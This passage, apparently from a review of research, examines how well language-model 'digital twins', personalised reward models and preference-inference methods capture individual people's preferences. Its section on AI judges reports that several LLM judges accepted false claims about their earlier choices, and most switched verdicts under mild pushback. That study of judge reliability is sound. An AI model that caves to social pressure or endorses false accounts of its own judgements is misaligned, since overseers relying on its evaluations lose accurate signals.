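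A formula for squared error shows why a weak correlation adds so little accuracy. Suppose people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1. If the predictions have a standard deviation of v, correlate with the answers at r and are too high or too low by d on average, then

**mean squared error = 1 + v² − 2rv + d²**

Predicting the true average for everyone gives an error of 1. With r = 0.2 and d = 0, the lowest possible error is 0.96, which the model reaches if v = 0.2. If v is more than 0.4, the error is above 1, so predicting the average would be better. The twins' averages also differed from people's by about 0.35 standard deviations, which adds roughly 0.12 to the error. Such a model could still help a company find its keenest customers, but it would help very little in predicting a particular customer's answer.

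Peng and colleagues criticise the twins for varying less than people, which the twins did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Less variation is a fault in a sample meant to be realistic, but it is desirable for predicting individuals, for the same reason that shrinkage is. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they compare different questions answered by the same person. Most people would rather have a free drink than pay $20 for one, so even a model of the average person will do well on this measure. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions and across people for six models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. Correlations across questions were medium to large.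 Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random guessing. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, about the same as in the original study.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

The demographic predictions in Peng and colleagues' study also came from a language model, so they may have been easy to beat. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared language models with methods that don't use one. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models people's demographics and asked for their answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The simplest alternative was a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The researchers also trained logistic regression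 and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

On the American questions, the language models at best equalled the lookup table and did worse than the trained methods. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The simpler methods had an advantage because they had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, but anyone who has such answers can use them. These language models weren't digital twins, since they had no personal history to work with. Still, the result makes it less impressive for a twin to match a language model that knows only demographics.

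*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests both personal histories and simpler methods. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and they then answered surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions. A prediction counts as accurate only if it exactly matches the person's answer.

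| Method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Boosted decision trees | Demographics and survey answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
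| The person's own retest after two weeks | | 79.5% |

This is the best evidence in favour of digital twins. Predictions from demographics beat guessing the most common answer by only about one point, while predictions from the interview and survey together beat it by 13.5 points, two thirds of the gap between guessing and the retest. The twins' input did not include the test questions, and the researchers removed test questions that overlapped substantially with other questions or the interview.

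Much of this gain doesn't require a language model, however. The boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, did as well as the best version of Claude without using the interviews. But both the trees and the fine-tuned model had to learn from other participants' answers to every question they predicted. Claude didn't need those answers, so a twin would be most useful for a question that nobody has answered yet.

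Peng and colleagues asked questions of that kind, and participants' histories helped much less. The General Social Survey covers established attitudes, and a person's views on religion or politics may reveal a lot about her other views, but her personality scores may reveal much less about how she would react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. The two studies also used different models and accuracy measures, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

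### Where a detailed history helps

Other studies also suggest that a person's history helps most in predicting their answers to closely related questions. Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to a personality questionnaire from different amounts of information about each person. The full profile worked best overall and clearly beat demographics, but the answers most relevant to personality did almost as well alone, and sometimes better.

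Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a 41-year survey, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, with Gemma 4, and the highest correlation across people was 0.59, with Qwen 3. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.59 could reduce squared error by up to 35 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a correlation of 0.2. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the twins received more of each person's answers, though the last quarter of the information added little. The held-out questions came from the same panel, which covers practical matters such as employment and household equipment, so some answers may have been easy to infer from others.

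How a history is organised makes a smaller difference. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, grouped 100 people's Twin-2K-500 answers under background, decision-making and values. This raised accuracy over the raw transcript by 1.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.2 with GPT-5.4-mini. The gains came largely from better predictions of which products people would buy. When all 17 tasks counted equally, only the gain with GPT-5.4-mini remained statistically significant.

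In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), Deng, Ye and Candogan replaced the transcript with seven answers, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for unusual brands, and added written rules for when each trait should affect a purchase. For 30 new people and 20 new products, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 57 to 62 per cent measured against people's first answers, and from 56 to 63 per cent against their second.

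A short, relevant profile therefore beat the full history. However, the answers and rules were selected using 400 purchase decisions by other people, so some of the gain may have come from that extra information. The improved twin's accuracy was also still poor for a yes-or-no question. People asked twice gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time. If they had turned down 62 per cent of the products, always predicting "no" would have been about as accurate as the improved twin.

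### People far from the average

An individual model should be most useful for people whom the average describes badly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Facebook posts. GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read a user's posts and answered a 60-question personality test as that user. The researchers compared the results with random draws from the population's score distribution and with the models' answers without any posts.

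Reading the posts did not consistently improve the models' predictions. The models did better for people with middling scores on a trait than for those with very high or low scores. Any method that uses shrinkage will show some of this pattern, but shrinkage wouldn't explain why the models sometimes did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. A model that describes everybody as outgoing, for instance, will look accurate for outgoing people.

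When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of her posts, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 could therefore express an unusual personality when told about it, but had more difficulty recognising that personality from the posts, which was the main problem. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

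*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on samples of 500 people from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. In one of its two tests, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers with no information about the person and 50.7 per cent with background facts such as age and income. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the earlier answers most relevant to each question, raised this to 53.1 per cent. Gemini did slightly better and Claude slightly worse. All three did worst for people with rare patterns of answers and on questions where answers varied most.

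### Noise or the model's own stereotypes?

Noise in people's answers can't explain most of these failures. Noise limits correlations to the square root of reliability, so reliability would have to be only 0.04 for noise alone to keep the average correlation at 0.2. Some of the shortfall may occur because a person's history contains little relevant information.

Averaging over many people removes most of the noise in their answers, but not the language model's own tendencies. In one Twin-2K-500 experiment, participants imagined a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5 per cent. When asked twice, 45.1 per cent refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8 per cent the second. GPT-4.1-mini predicted refusal for only 4 per cent of them. Participants also showed the usual anchoring effect when they guessed the number of African countries in the United Nations,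 but the model gave the correct number for 98.8 per cent of their copies, which made them worse copies of people who didn't know it.

These errors depend on the language model. Of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. All six models predicted the same people's answers, so noise in those answers can't explain the gap.

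Stereotypes about demographic groups are another source of error. Chen and colleagues found that Americans' politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the language models' predictions. Noise in people's answers accounts for little of this gap. If the answers had a reliability of 0.6, politics would still explain only 2.5 per cent of the variation without noise. The 67 per cent is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because a model given only demographics has little else on which to base different predictions. The models also made differences between groups two to four times too large, which is stronger evidence, although always choosing a group's most likely answer can also exaggerate differences.

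Full profiles don't remove this problem. Peng and colleagues found that the full-profile twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to people's actual answers. This is only weak evidence of stereotyping, since human answers contain noise that both sets of predictions lack. But the twins also did worse on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable, and tended to give those answers. They were more likely than the people they copied to report choosing online content to influence later recommendations. A company that used such twins to study strategization would overestimate how common it is.

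Most of these studies use survey answers both to build the twins and to test them, so a twin that repeats a person's distortions will score well. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, in which they could share with others or keep more for themselves. The interview and survey did not improve predictions of these choices. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. This noise left little room for improvement, and the model predicted more calculating choices than people made, so the results don't prove that participants had misdescribed themselves. But they show that interview and survey answers which predict what people say about themselves may not help predict what they do when it costs them money.

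## Do reward models fitted to each user beat one shared model?

Developers who train a language model on human judgements have to decide whether to aim for what people in general prefer or what each user prefers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

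### Three designs

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that pair is

**loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))**

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs, and the model can then score responses that nobody has compared. Instead of retraining the language model, developers can also generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling.

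A shared model uses the same r(x, y) for everyone. At the other extreme, each user u has a separate network r_u(x, y), trained only on that user's comparisons. A compromise called reward factorization learns a set of features φ from everybody's comparisons and gives each user a few weights w of her own:

**r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_kφ_k(x, y)**

Suppose the first feature measures brevity and the second measures formality. Response A scores 2 for brevity and −1 for formality, and response B scores −1 for brevity and 1 for formality. A user who cares only about brevity has weights of 1 and 0 and prefers A by 3 points, while a user who cares only about formality has weights of 0 and 1 and prefers B by 2. A new user needs to provide only enough comparisons to estimate her two weights, whereas a separate network trained for her would also have to learn to measure brevity and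 formality from her comparisons.

### Room for personalisation

Separate models can help only if users disagree with each other and each user is fairly consistent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the possible gain the "room for personalization", which is the gap between a shared model's accuracy and individual users' consistency. If a shared model predicts 80 per cent of choices correctly and users make their usual choice 85 per cent of the time, a personal model can gain at most 5 percentage points.

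Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. In TL;DR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used data from the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. The other two datasets are synthetic. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users, and P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so noise doesn't limit how well a model can predict them.

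The table shows accuracy with the largest training sets. The last column is for a shared network that also learns a short numerical code for each user, an approach similar to reward factorization.

| Dataset | Users' agreement with the majority vote | Shared model | Separate models | Shared network with user codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (real) | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
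| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |

On P-SOUPS, the shared model did no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because the users' preferences were designed to cancel out. On the real summaries, most methods did about equally well. A reward model that Dong and colleagues had not trained on these annotators' choices scored 65 per cent, higher than every method except the network with user codes.

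The majority vote matched the five annotators' choices 81 to 87 per cent of the time, though these figures are probably slightly too high because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The shared model predicted their choices correctly only 64 per cent of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to predict the majority, and a better shared model could correct those without personalisation. We don't know how much personalisation could improve on the majority vote, because nobody asked these annotators the same question twice. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, but they take that number from reliability coefficients for surveys, which don't measure how often a person would repeat a choice.

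### Does personalisation make a model less safe?

Dong and colleagues also report that personalisation harms safety and reasoning, an effect they call a "personalization tax". Their starting reward model scored 92 per cent on the safety questions of a standard test, RewardBench, and 84 per cent on the reasoning questions. After further training on individual P-SOUPS users, the scores fell to 82 and 77 per cent. With PersonalLLM they fell to 88 and 83 per cent, and with the real summaries they didn't fall.

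But a shared model trained on the same data lost more. Its scores fell to 70 per cent for safety and 58 per cent for reasoning on P-SOUPS, and to 83 and 75 per cent on PersonalLLM. The training data therefore seem to have caused the damage, and separate models limited it, perhaps because each learned from consistent labels. These results are a reason to check safety after any further training on preferences, but they are not evidence that fitting models to individuals makes them unsafe.

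### Ten answers instead of thousands

Separate models look much worse in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). One of its two datasets has 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short or formal answers. The other is PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, to which the researchers added simulated judgements because few real users had rated the same responses. The researchers learned a set of shared features from one group of users, then estimated how new users weight those features from a few answers.

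With fewer than ten answers per new user, factorization predicted choices 10 to 15 per cent better than the shared model on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Separate models did poorly and would have needed about 25 times as many answers to match factorization. Fifteen comparisons that the method selected as informative were more useful than 40 random ones.

The amount of data per user explains most of the difference between the two studies. Dong and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, enough for a separate network to learn a simulated user's consistent tastes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' study, new users gave at most a few dozen answers, enough to estimate a few weights but not to train a network.

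A shared network with user codes needs less data from each user only if it has already learned the features from other users' data. When Dong and colleagues trained on 1,000 P-SOUPS comparisons, separate models scored 74 per cent and the shared network scored 55 per cent. With 10,000 comparisons, the shared network scored 83 per cent and the separate models 79 per cent.

Dong and colleagues also tested new users, simulated by mixing the reward models in PersonalLLM. The shared model predicted 74 per cent of their choices. Using the model of the most similar existing user, much like the doppelgänger method for jokes, gave 73 to 75 per cent. Training the shared model further on 30 to 300 of a new user's own comparisons lowered its accuracy to 71 to 73 per cent. A model trained beforehand to adapt to many users reached 83 per cent with 30 comparisons, close to the 85 per cent that separate models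 reached with full data.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the features have to come from data that record who made each comparison. Its simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from a new user, factorization predicted about 70 per cent of that user's choices. When the researchers took the features from an ordinary shared model and fitted only the weights to the user, the result was no better than the shared model, apparently because training on pooled comparisons had discarded the distinctions on which users differed. Networks with more parameters fitted to each user also did poorly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

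Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of such models for people outside the training data. More comparisons from the same annotators reduce this limit only up to a point, because those annotators may differ from everyone else. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. This is good for learning what people have in common, but a separate model for each person would have only one comparison to learn from.

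### Does factorization work for real people?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses, which the method used to estimate their weights. They then chose between GPT-4o's default response and a personalised version on 15 more prompts. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent).

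However, the test did not include responses adjusted to the average volunteer's taste or to another volunteer's. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o normally gives, a shared adjustment would also have won many of these comparisons. The experiment shows that people liked the adjusted responses, but not how much of the benefit came from fitting them to the individual.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, compared a shared model with four earlier personalised methods, including Shenfeld and colleagues' version of factorization. On the most diverse simulated users in their version of PersonalLLM, the shared model averaged 90.4 per cent and the personalised methods between 86.6 and 89.0 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 94.4 per cent for users in its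 training data but only 81.1 per cent for new users, compared with 90.5 per cent for the shared model. This contradicts the earlier finding that a few answers are enough to beat a shared model, but it isn't decisive, because researchers may tune their rivals' methods less carefully than their own.

Lee and colleagues blame scarce data. The users in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations each on average. Their own method represents a user's preferences as a range of possibilities, which is wider when she has given few or conflicting answers. It also relies on patterns learned from all users. Like shrinkage, the method keeps a handful of answers from having too much influence. It reached 95.3 per cent on the diverse simulated users. The gains were much smaller on the real comparisons, where it reached 62.9 per cent on TL;DR against 60.9 for the shared model, and 61.8 per cent on PRISM against 60.1.

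Real people are harder to predict than simulated ones, and personalisation helps less with them. Noise would explain both facts, but so would greater agreement among real users than among simulated ones. These datasets don't include repeated comparisons, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In another experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed when few labels were reversed. With 10 per cent reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

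Wu concludes that reward models can deteriorate without developers noticing. But random labelling errors should shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. Suppose annotators prefer one response 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If 16.3 per cent of the labels are then reversed at random, the annotators appear to prefer it 77 per cent of the time, and the difference falls to 1.2. The better response still scores higher, so accuracy, which measures only the order, should change little. The smaller differences still matter in reinforcement learning, where developers balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

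Random errors also make the estimates less precise, and this affects individual models most. For close comparisons, reversing a share s of the labels reduces the information in the data to about (1 − 2s)² of its original amount. With s at 16.3 per cent, a shared model fitted to 160,800 comparisons still has the equivalent of about 73,000 correct ones, which is plenty, but a model fitted to one user's 20 answers has the equivalent of about nine.

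Non-random errors can do more damage than random ones. Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest score differences, and this almost destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest differences left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of a model trained on the original labels on 40 per cent of test pairs after the first reversal and 23 per cent after the second.

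Wu's explanation is that close comparisons contribute most to what a reward model learns. The loss formula partly supports this, since a pair the model already ranks correctly by 3 points affects training about a tenth as much as a tie. But a reversed label on such a pair would have a very large effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

People are also least consistent on close comparisons, as the kidney choices showed, but this inconsistency differs from Wu's experiment, which reversed every label in the group. An annotator who can't decide between two responses picks each about half the time, which removes information about the pair but doesn't train the model toward the opposite preference. The experiment is a better guide to persistent distortion. For example, if annotators choose the longer response whenever they are unsure, their errors on close pairs all favor longer responses.

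Wu tested whether reward models trained on corrupted labels choose worse responses. He had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to pick the highest-scoring ones, and judged those with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were wrong, because such labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but even random scores would show this rise, since the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising score that the responses are improving.

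### AI judges

Some developers replace human annotators with language models, which are cheaper and don't get tired. Wu tested 15 of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in a version of the choice blindness experiment. Each judge compared two responses and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the judge for preferring the response it had rejected and asked for reasons. Nine of the judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent.

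The judges seem to have done far better than the human participants, but they could still read their earlier answers in the conversation. When Wu had them first state a choice without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four judges. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although its original choice was still in the conversation.

Disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the judge's choice but added that the other response was much better and the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched to the other response in 91.4 per cent of trials. This median covers 13 judges, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two.

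A developer avoids both problems by asking a judge once and recording the first answer. The results matter more for systems in which judges discuss their verdicts or see someone else's opinion first. An AI judge set to avoid randomness gives nearly the same answer every time, so it looks highly reliable, but any bias it has recurs throughout the dataset. Replacing many human annotators with one AI judge can therefore reduce noise but increase the shared distortion m.

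### The case for personalisation

Average accuracy can hide a small group that a shared model serves badly. Barreto and colleagues describe a question for which 51 per cent of users prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49 per cent of users every time. If it varies its responses in proportion to their popularity, it disappoints everyone about half the time. A system with access to each user's preference could satisfy all of them.

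Noise reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If users choose their usual favourite only 80 per cent of the time, the popular response matches 50.6 per cent of choices, while a perfect personal model matches 80 per cent.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, training favours directness, and users in the minority on several such questions get a model that suits them badly on each one. A shared Bradley-Terry model can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, although Gârbacea claims otherwise, because it gives a large score difference in the first case and none in the second. However, it can't distinguish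 an even split between people with firm opinions from a population in which nobody cares.

One simulated user in Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM data shows how badly a shared model can fail. The shared model predicted this user's choices correctly only 35 per cent of the time. The majority vote matched them 33 per cent of the time, so reversing it would have matched 67 per cent. A model fitted to this user alone reached 71 per cent. The network with user codes, the best method on average, reached only 57 per cent, presumably because it relied too much on data from users with opposite tastes. Shrinkage can similarly pull the estimate for an exceptional baseball player too far towards the average.

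The example is limited evidence about human minorities because this user is a reward model, and its unusual choices may come from quirks in its training that no group of people shares. But the example does show that an average over users can hide a complete failure for one of them, so developers should report accuracy for each user or group.

Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making things worse for the majority. Dong and colleagues' results for individual users only partly support this. Separate models were more accurate than the shared one for six of the eight simulated users but less accurate for the other two, by 2 and 5 percentage points. The network with user codes was at least as accurate as the shared model for all eight, though it improved accuracy for the unusual user less than a separate model did. These simulated users were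 perfectly consistent and supplied plenty of data. If users gave few or noisy answers, personalisation would probably reduce accuracy for more of them.

Personalisation also has risks that accuracy doesn't measure. Gârbacea mentions filter bubbles, manipulation, and models that hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which safety rules stay the same for everyone while things such as tone and detail vary by user. This seems sensible for style, where mistakes do little harm. But if a user picks learned-sounding answers because she knows that the developer records her choices, a model fitted to her will give her more of them.

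### Personal preference or better answer?

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to test personal preferences separately from general quality. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it. They then tested whether reward models scored the first response higher.

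In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, yet the best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 per cent of pairs correct. This suggests that one response was often better for almost anyone, though Ma and colleagues take the result as evidence that reward models handle personalisation badly. Human annotators' helpfulness ratings also support the first interpretation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the preferred responses averaged between 4.89 and 4.97 in the three areas, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal requirements partly overlap with general ones, but they also describe the pairs as differing only in personal fit.

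Another test compared a shared Bradley-Terry model with four personalised methods, all trained on other data. Two of the personalised methods beat the shared model by 6 to 10 percentage points on lifestyle and society but did slightly worse on art. The third was at most 1.5 points better, and the fourth did no better than guessing. The comparison puts the personalised methods at a disadvantage because they normally learn from several of a user's questions, and this dataset has only one per user.

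Giving existing reward models ten items from a user's history made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned the history into a short list of what the user probably wanted. Short, relevant profiles sometimes helped digital twins in the same way. But the labels in the reward model benchmark come from how Gemini wrote the responses, not from users' choices, so the benchmark can't show whether users would have preferred the responses that covered their lists.

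## Can the distortions be corrected?

If a service knew that a viewer added 1.5 stars to every documentary, it could subtract them and recover her preference. But it can't tell from the ratings how large the distortion is, or even whether it raises or lowers them.

### One choice, two readings

Suppose a viewer picks a comedy over a documentary on a video service. She may want the comedy and choose what she wants, or want the documentary and choose the opposite of what she wants. Although the second explanation sounds absurd, both predict the same choices if she follows the same rule every evening, however many evenings the service observes.

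*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which states how much she values each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. An observer who could predict everything she does therefore still couldn't rule out any preferences from her behaviour alone.

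Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The simplest explanations include one in which the viewer values whatever she does and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify her biases, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore favour a wrong one.

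This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later blog post, Armstrong answers a commenter, Veedrac, who compares preferences to temperature. Veedrac argues that some things really are hotter than others, whether a scale assigns higher numbers to hot things or to cold ones, and that people likewise really do prefer a happy life to one of agony. Armstrong replies that people recognise each other's preferences through a shared capacity for empathy, which an AI lacks unless someone builds it in. They disagree about whether preferences are objective facts, but on either view a video service needs information or an assumption that isn't in its viewing records.

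Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. A modest one is that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike. This rules out the reversed reading, but it doesn't show whether an average rating of 4.5 stars reflects a preference of 4.5 or a preference of 3 with 1.5 stars of distortion.

### How accurate must the model of the person be?

Any model of how people choose will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small mistake in the model can, in the worst case, lead to a large mistake in the inferred preferences. For actions that vary continuously, such as steering a car, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but has very different preferences from the inferred ones. However, this person has to deviate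 from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

They also give a condition that prevents such failures. As the numbers describing the preferences change, the logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards by at least some minimum amount c. Then

**expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour**

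The error on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more valuable to someone never makes her less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found that small model errors did little harm in simulated navigation tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, including when the data came from human players.

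People who hide their tastes may break this condition. For example, a viewer who is embarrassed by her viewing history might avoid reality shows more carefully the more she enjoys them, so that a higher value leads to fewer views.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. Hong and colleagues compare two sets of preferences by the distance between the numbers describing them, and Skalse and Abate object that preferences with similar numbers can lead to opposite choices. For example, someone who scores comedies at +0.01 would choose to watch them, while someone who scores them at −0.01 would avoid them. Using a measure based on how preferences rank possible courses of action, they prove that a tiny mistake about how much someone discounts the future, or about the consequences of her actions, can produce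 an inferred preference almost unrelated to her real one.

Suppose a viewer values next month's enjoyment at 0.91 of this month's, but the model assumes 0.90. The model could wrongly attribute to one of her actions an extra loss of 9,000 points this month and an extra gain of 10,000 next month. These cancel at a rate of 0.90, so they don't affect how well the model fits her behaviour. At her true rate they add up to a gain of 100 points, which would outweigh a real preference of 1 point for comedies.

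This is also a worst case. A method that kept the inferred values small would be unlikely to add such large amounts. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible preferences might help, as long as the true ones aren't excluded. Their discounting examples also matter less for a single film rating than for a series of actions with later consequences.

A wrong assumption about the amount of noise does much less damage. In the standard model of noisy choice, it stretches or shrinks all the inferred values but preserves their order.

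Mistakes about which options people had can be worse. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone choose a pack of peanuts in a supermarket. If she didn't notice the cheaper packs but the robot assumes she did, it may conclude that she likes spending money. In extreme cases, such mistakes lead the robot to infer the opposite of the person's true preference. A video service makes a similar mistake if it treats a choice from the first row of its home page as a choice from the whole catalogue.

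*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from irrational behaviour with the harm from misunderstanding it. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. An observer who wrongly assumes that she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. In simulations, such assumptions did far more damage to the inferred preferences than the irrationality did. When the observer knew what kind of irrationality to expect, the irrationality sometimes made the preferences easier to infer.

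### A second kind of evidence

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes estimating a person's biases by observing her on tasks where her goal is already known, then using those biases to infer her unknown goals in other tasks. For example, if a confidential study shows that a viewer rates documentaries 1.5 stars higher in public, the service can subtract 1.5 from her other public documentary ratings. This assumes that her confidential answers are honest and that she inflates her ratings of all documentaries equally. Hong and colleagues, discussing the same work, note that learning biases is harder without any known goals.

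Response times can indicate how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference leads to a quick decision. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews the theoretical and experimental support for this link. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a simple version of the model, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model if one ignores the response times.

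Suppose one viewer prefers comedies strongly enough to choose them 98.2 per cent of the time. In the simple version, a viewer with twice as strong a preference chooses them 99.97 per cent of the time. Telling these viewers apart by their choices alone would take hundreds of choices, but the second viewer decides in about half the time. This is consistent with *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which found that response times add most information when preferences are strong.

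A shared Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a population split between people with firm, opposing opinions from one in which nobody cares. Response times could help, but some people answer slowly because they are cautious, and others may be distracted. Speed also doesn't show that an answer is sincere, because someone who has learned to give impressive answers may give them quickly.

### Asking differently

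Repeating a question reduces the noise but leaves any persistent distortion untouched, and it takes up more of each person's time.

Anonymity gives people less reason to distort their answers, because it hides them from anyone who might disapprove. In the donation experiment described earlier, more people supported the anti-immigration organisation when promised complete anonymity. But anonymity won't stop a viewer from flattering herself. It also prevents the service from linking her answers to her account, so the service can't use them to model her individual preferences.

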